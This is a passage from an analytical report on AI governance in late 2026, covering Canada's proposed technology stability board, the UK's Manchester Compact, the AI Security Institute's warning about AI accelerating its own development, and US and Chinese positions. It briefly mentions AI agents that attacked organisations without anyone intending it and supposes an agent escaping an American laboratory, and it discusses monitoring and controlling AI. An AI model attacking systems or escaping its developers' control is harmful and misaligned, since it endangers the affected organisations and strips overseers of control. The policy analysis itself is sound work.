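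Solomon's descriptions do not make clear whether the board would test models itself. Testing would require scientists, secure computers and access to unreleased models. If the board only helped countries cooperate, national institutes could do the testing and the board could manage with a small secretariat. The comparison with the FSB suggests Carney had the smaller organisation in mind.

### How the Financial Stability Board gets results

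The G20 created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. Carney became its chairman in November 2011, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It does not inspect banks, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

The FSB relies on its members to put its work into practice. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. A separate committee of regulators decides how much extra capital these banks need, and national regulators add that requirement to their own rules and enforce it. For example, a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and a surcharge of 1.5 per cent must fund another $15 billion of its assets with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. Members also review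 one another's progress and publish the results, so a country that ignores the rules risks embarrassment and other countries' distrust.

A technology stability board could work in the same way. Its members would agree on which developers to supervise, which tests models should pass and what should happen when they fail, and national regulators would enforce the agreement. But the FSB's members already had regulators with power over banks, while few governments outside the EU have a regulator with power over frontier developers. Unless more countries create one by law, the board would mostly coordinate advice.

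The FSB's own work on AI has the same weakness. It may change how banks use AI, but the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, cannot tell an AI company to delay a model. On 31 August, a week before Coxon resigned, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier models and cyberattacks. He asked authorities to support "safe and responsible model release", according to FSB (2026). *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reports that on 30 September Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, urged governments to do more testing before models are launched. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes 12 practices that the FSB has drafted for banks and other firms that adopt AI.

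Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI may eventually need a stricter model, a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). A UN agency sets minimum standards for aviation, and national regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Countries generally accept one another's certificates, but can refuse those that fall below the minimum. Unlike a body modelled on the FSB, an AI regime of this kind would require developers to prove that their systems are safe. It would also take longer to build, because engineers understand aircraft failures much better than AI failures.

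### What already exists

Several international bodies already work on AI safety, and none of them can require anything of a company.

| Body | What it does | Why it cannot compel a company |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Helps government testers to compare and improve their methods | It has no legal powers, and most members test unreleased models only with the developer's consent |
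| UN scientific panel on AI | Brings together 40 experts to assess the evidence and report every year | Its mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy |
| OECD | Sets AI principles for governments and collects companies' reports on their safety practices | The principles are not legally binding and the reports are voluntary |
| AI summits | Produce declarations by governments and pledges by companies | Nobody can penalise a company that breaks its pledge |

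The network comes closest to what Solomon described. It began in November 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including Canada and the United States, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are technical organisations, so they can agree on how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, but they have no authority to decide together what to do about a dangerous result. Adding a board of ministers or regulators could give the network that authority.

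The summits have produced more ambitious promises. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Companies can revise such promises, as Anthropic did with its own in February 2026. Governments also agree less than they did. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries backed the declaration at the 2025 summit, but that the United States and Britain did not sign, with Britain citing "national interest".

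The Paris declaration of November 2026 covers much of the proposed board's work. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and protocols. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta were not on the published list.

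The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This commitment means little in a country whose authorities have set no such standards. A board could help if its members agreed on the standards and each made them law at home. It could also give countries one place to send incident reports.

To deal with Coxon's main worry, the board would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. Solomon is not known to have proposed that.

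### The response from the G7 and Washington

No other G7 government appears to have publicly endorsed Carney's board by name, or rejected it. Several preferred their own forums. Japan has promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers that the G7 agreed in 2023. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that the Japanese prime minister and the French president agreed in April 2026 to advance international AI governance in line with that process. France had hosted the November meeting in Paris, and Britain planned to work through its G20 presidency.

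The G7's digital ministers had also adopted a joint declaration in Paris. According to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, the declaration supports "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and wider adoption by businesses, especially small ones. Such general support for safety does not commit a government to a new institution. Canada was the only G7 country to sign both the Paris declaration and the 20-country statement in September, which raised the possibility of an international institution.

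In February, before Carney's interview, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). In September, Trump gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

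Carney could answer that the United States already belongs to the FSB, which cannot override its members' laws, so a similar board for AI would not have to be a form of global governance. But this argument works only if the board is limited to coordination. Washington has more reason to object if Solomon wants an international body that evaluates American models before their release.

### Starting with allies

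The strongest reason to begin with a few allies is speed. Governments that already share intelligence may trust one another with details of a model's weaknesses, and fewer members could block a decision. The group could expand later, as the FSB did. It grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 set up in 1999 and the G20 widened ten years later to include China and other large emerging economies. The example is also a warning, because the smaller forum was in place before the 2008 crisis and did not prevent it.

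A board without China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Gomez, who sat beside Carney at the June meeting, spoke afterwards of aligning standards "between the democracies", but also said that the country in second place in AI was not a democracy. China might see a board of American allies as an attempt to contain it, and become less willing to join later.

Leaving out the United States would be worse, because the board would have no authority over the companies that Coxon accused. Those companies might cooperate voluntarily, as they did in Paris, but the White House could ask them not to, as it had over British testing. The board would have only the options open to the signatories of the September appeal, such as pooling incident reports and setting conditions for sales. That may be enough to justify creating it, but it would fall well short of overseeing frontier AI development.

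Carney met Chinese President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and the Canadian government says they agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. EconoTimes notes that the government's account includes no coordinating body or timetable. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Carney called the absence of global governance "an enormous risk". The dangers he cited included biological threats and harm to the economy, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Rival governments can accept these measures more easily than a joint decision on whether a company may release a model.

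### The proposal in late November and December

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres made a broader proposal, asking UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

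A UN framework would give a say to countries that a board of allies would exclude. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries some computing power. Canada's proposal, as Carney and Solomon have described it, includes no such help. But a framework that needs agreement among more than 190 governments could easily take more than a year, or end up too vague to restrain anyone.

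On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Nearly three months after Carney's interview, Canada had not announced a charter, budget, list of members or founding date for the board.

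## October to December: the UK seeks a G20 agreement

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was at a point where it "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". In a government release that afternoon, he called this a "dangerous tipping point" and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

Less than twelve weeks earlier, he had answered Ed Davey with a few sentences about national security and AI's benefits. His plan to use the G20 was already public by late September. The November announcement added a specific danger to address, recursive self-improvement, and a first outline of what countries should agree. In between, companies and an outside evaluator had produced new evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, and MPs had spent two months pressing ministers to decide what to do.

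### The government's indecision in the autumn

On 16 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject, and enclosed an article he had published in The Times. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 8 October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

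Byrne's committee held a hearing on 13 October. It had told the companies in advance that it might ask whether the law should require safety testing before release, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It had also said it might ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including evidence that human control may be failing.

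Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, then representatives of the four companies, then officials. Byrne said afterwards that the companies were in "disarray" over the rules and that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". His remarks appear in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), which announced a long-term inquiry.

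### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report from that inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

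The MPs identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Several of the others depend on that definition. For example, the committee found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, but an official with those powers would need to know how dangerous a model must be to justify using them.

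Three gaps limit the evidence available to officials: the institute has no statutory right to examine models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Once people have copied those files, an order to withdraw the model comes too late. Chinese developers increasingly release their models this way.

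The MPs found too few controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their own models before release. This gap is the closest to Coxon's warning, and a developer using an unreleased model to build a successor would fall within it.

The remaining gaps concern what happens when something goes wrong: compulsory incident reporting, liability and redress for those harmed, and protection for whistleblowers.

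The committee argued that no single kind of law would be enough, and listed five that may be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Criminal penalties could punish someone who used an AI system to attack a hospital, but would do little if a system attacked one without anyone intending it, as AI agents attacked other organisations in the summer. A duty on developers would cover that case, but Britain would struggle to enforce it against a laboratory in California.

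The report also challenges the view, which ministers put forward in January, that regulation might make Britain less competitive. The MPs argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Drawing on OECD estimates, they said AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures estimate what AI could add to productivity. They do not show that safety laws would increase adoption, although the recent incidents make it plausible that having no such laws could reduce it.

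Alongside the report, the committee asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. It therefore wanted both domestic law and an international agreement.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, wrote Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November, which he published the next day. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), they said that companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development".

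Much of that evidence comes from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, gives several of the figures. OpenAI reports that, for every day one of its researchers works, AI agents do almost six eight-hour days of work under that researcher's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of these several-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development, with people only supervising, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

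Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding shares.

These figures show how much work companies now give to AI, not how much faster their models improve. An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a researcher's, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as leading a project. Even if AI did Anthropic's 26 per cent instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, and research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Scarce computing power, or slow steps that still need people, can hold back the whole process.

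METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. This is better evidence of acceleration because it concerns improvement in the models themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first OpenAI model to be rated "High" for self-improvement on the company's own risk scale.

De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the acceleration would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without people. They did not claim that recursive self-improvement had begun or would begin. Overall, they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

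The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the statement that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the official transcript, Burnham says this himself after quoting from the letter. He was somewhat more definite about the trend than the passages he read out.

The letter argues for acting despite the uncertainty because clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits for proof will have little time left to act on it. But anyone could make the same argument at any date, whatever the evidence. Ministers can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance which measurements would make them act, such as the share of research that AI leads and how long the agents work without help.

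The letter was much less tentative about safety methods. Faisal quotes its statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also told Burnham that no reliable evidence shows current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Evan Hubinger had said nearly the same about Anthropic in September. The institute's assessment was harder to dismiss as an attempt to raise a company's valuation because it came from the government's own testers.

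### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee, which Meg Hillier chairs, consists of the chairs of other Commons committees and questions the prime minister about every area of policy. Byrne, Chi Onwurah and Alex Sobel attended Burnham's first appearance before it on 30 November.

Hillier first asked about a cyberattack the previous Friday on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The department had taken services offline as a precaution. Payments continued and there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen, but people could not make or update claims online, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

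Byrne then asked how Burnham would improve defences against such attacks and deal with AI that improves AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham read from the letter and called for "a new conversation about AI". He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He said he did not want to suggest that "all is doom", and spoke of AI's potential for health research.

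The attack made the warning seem more urgent but is weak evidence for it. Criminals or a hostile state can attack a government department using an AI system that follows their instructions, and better cyber defences would help against such attacks. But recursive self-improvement could go wrong even if nobody involved meant any harm. Reported attacks may also have risen partly because organisations have become better at recognising when AI is involved.

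Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne said that Burnham's principles echoed his committee's report, and asked whether the companies would accept them, given how much Anthropic had redacted from METR's work. Burnham answered that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there wanted governments to intervene because "even they are becoming worried". He did not say that the companies would accept his principles.

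### The four parts of the Manchester Compact

The compact is named after the city where Burnham will host the G20 leaders in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails", each in a sentence or less. Burnham described them to MPs as the start of a conversation, and most of what they would require is still undecided.

#### Human oversight

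The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham spoke of control "at every level". Companies would need ways to monitor and stop their systems, and states would need the authority to enforce this.

According to the institute, nobody knows how to guarantee the first half of this. If the G20 took it literally, companies would have to stop developing more capable models until someone found a method. If it means only that developers should try, they could say they already do.

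The second half is more practical, but people cannot watch everything. According to ai-monitor's report of the institute's letter, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. If each made one important decision an hour and a person needed a minute to check it, Anthropic would need 500 people checking continuously. Companies will therefore have to use AI to monitor AI. The compact would have to settle which decisions still need a person and whether a company must stop when its monitoring fails.

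#### Disclosure of risks and incidents

Developers would have to be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks. Governments would presumably have to agree on what counts as an incident, set a deadline and share the reports with one another. Burnham has not said how they would do this.

A model that doubles the speed of its developer's research may matter more than an agent that breaks into a company's network, but only the break-in is clearly an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic provided the institute's figures on AI-led research voluntarily. A requirement to report such figures regularly, including to officials bound to secrecy, would give governments some warning of the acceleration that the institute fears they will notice too late. It would also raise the objection that Anthropic made to Byrne's committee, that full disclosure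 could help competitors go faster.

#### Independent checks

Under the third part, independent experts could check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested to MPs that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". That detail is not in the release, though it may be the plan's most important idea. An embedded expert could see how a company uses a model internally and follow training as it happens, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch.

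The compact would have to determine who employs the experts, whom they tell when they find a problem, and whether they can stop a training run. An expert whom the company pays and can dismiss would have little independence. Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise, which could save them the cost of building their own. He asked companies to cooperate with the institute but announced no power to make them do so.

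#### Beneficial use

The last part is that AI should be a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors". Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors.

No government is likely to object to medicine, but keeping models from bad actors is more contentious because it conflicts with open-weight release, which lets anyone use a model. It could also alarm countries that already fear being shut out, a fear Pakistan's foreign minister expressed at the United Nations in September. Burnham has not said who would decide which users are bad actors, or whether poorer countries would get guaranteed access.

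The legal form is also undecided. A "compact" could be a treaty with inspections or a few paragraphs in a summit declaration. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Those details should show how much of the outline Britain can turn into testable requirements.

### A Cabinet committee and no AI bill

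Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees bring together the ministers responsible for a subject, and their decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle the disagreements that Breese described in October. Its brief is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so ministers will continue to argue there about growth and regulation, and the prime minister will decide.

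The UK government may not produce an AI bill soon. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for such a law in September, calling the existing legal landscape "patchy and confused". The government had also rejected Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

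Burnham reportedly gave MPs two main reasons for seeking an agreement first: decisive choices had to be made in this period, and the G20 presidency let Britain bring countries together. Jurisdiction was probably another reason. Byrne's committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models and are beyond the reach of British law.

The business committee's findings suggest two objections. Until a law exists, the institute will keep depending on permission, as it did when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September. Britain would also be asking other countries to support independent checks that it doesn't require at home. Burnham could still negotiate if Britain passed a modest law on access and incident reporting.

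Burnham admitted that the world cannot wait for the Manchester summit, according to The Straits Times. If he thinks a year is too long to wait for an agreement, it is also a long time to postpone a law that Parliament could pass without anyone else's consent. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timeline could still "shift dramatically", as it has in his first months in office.

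Meanwhile, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover essential services such as energy, water and health, along with data centres and IT providers, and require them to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should also cover government services, including the benefits system. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

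These measures should limit the damage that AI-assisted attackers can do. They place duties mostly on possible victims and leave a company free to automate its own research.

### Washington, Beijing and the compact's prospects

The compact depends most on the United States and China, which had begun to talk about AI without Britain. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit with China.

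Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

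Trump's position had softened since September. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites a post from that month in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. In the same remarks he accepted that AI's "bad elements" need to be managed carefully.

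Burnham seems to have chosen his language with this in mind. He told MPs that his four points could begin a conversation about global guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". Beijing's wording on human control is also very close to Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control. A statement to that effect at the Manchester summit looks achievable, but it would add little to the G20 leaders' 2023 New Delhi declaration, which already listed human oversight among the issues that responsible AI development must address. Such a general statement would not settle which humans should be in control or require any company to change what it does.

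Countries also have a reasonable chance of agreeing on disclosure, at least for serious incidents, because the United States and China have already agreed in principle to tell each other about them. The two may prefer to keep those reports between themselves. That could still prevent one from mistaking an accident for an attack, but Britain would not be told if an agent escaped from an American laboratory.

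Independent checks face the most resistance. The Trump administration had rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations, and its request in September that companies delay British testing showed that it was wary of letting even a close ally examine models first. China would be at least as reluctant to let foreign experts into its laboratories. The US also has limited capacity to carry out checks. ABC News puts the budget of the US counterpart to the AI Security Institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

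The G20 normally works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree. In November 2025 it adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States boycotted the summit, so American opposition would not necessarily prevent an agreement. But an AI compact without the United States would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the US-based laboratories that prompted Burnham's warning.

The leading AI companies could make American participation more likely. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the Saturday before the committee session, and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman. If the companies asked Washington for common rules on verification, the administration would find it harder to argue that the rules harm American industry. They have asked for coordination before, and Trump attacked Amodei for it in September. The most likely outcome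 for 2027 is therefore agreement on human control and some incident reporting, while independent checks remain voluntary.

### Whether the policy came from Coxon

Neither the government's release nor Burnham's published exchange with Byrne mentions Coxon. When Byrne asked about the companies, Burnham said his intervention came from the institute and from conversations with the companies and with other leaders.

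The closest official link to Coxon's resignation is in Parliament. Koopman (2026) reported on 16 September, in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, that Coxon had received an invitation to give evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists former OpenAI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, as witnesses for 13 October, but not Coxon. The committee announced its inquiry the next day and cited "safety expert resignations" among its reasons. It may have meant other people, because it was describing "another week" of friction over AI safety and Coxon had left five weeks earlier.

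Later evidence explains the November warning better. METR published its estimate that month, and the institute's letter relied on company data showing how quickly AI's share of research had grown during the year. The attack on the benefits system came three days before the session. This would have given Burnham reason to speak about recursive self-improvement even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

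Coxon may still have helped make the subject politically important. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July, and Coxon's posts were among the most widely seen warnings of that period. Amodei, whose company Coxon had left, had a more direct influence, since Burnham consulted him two days before the announcement.
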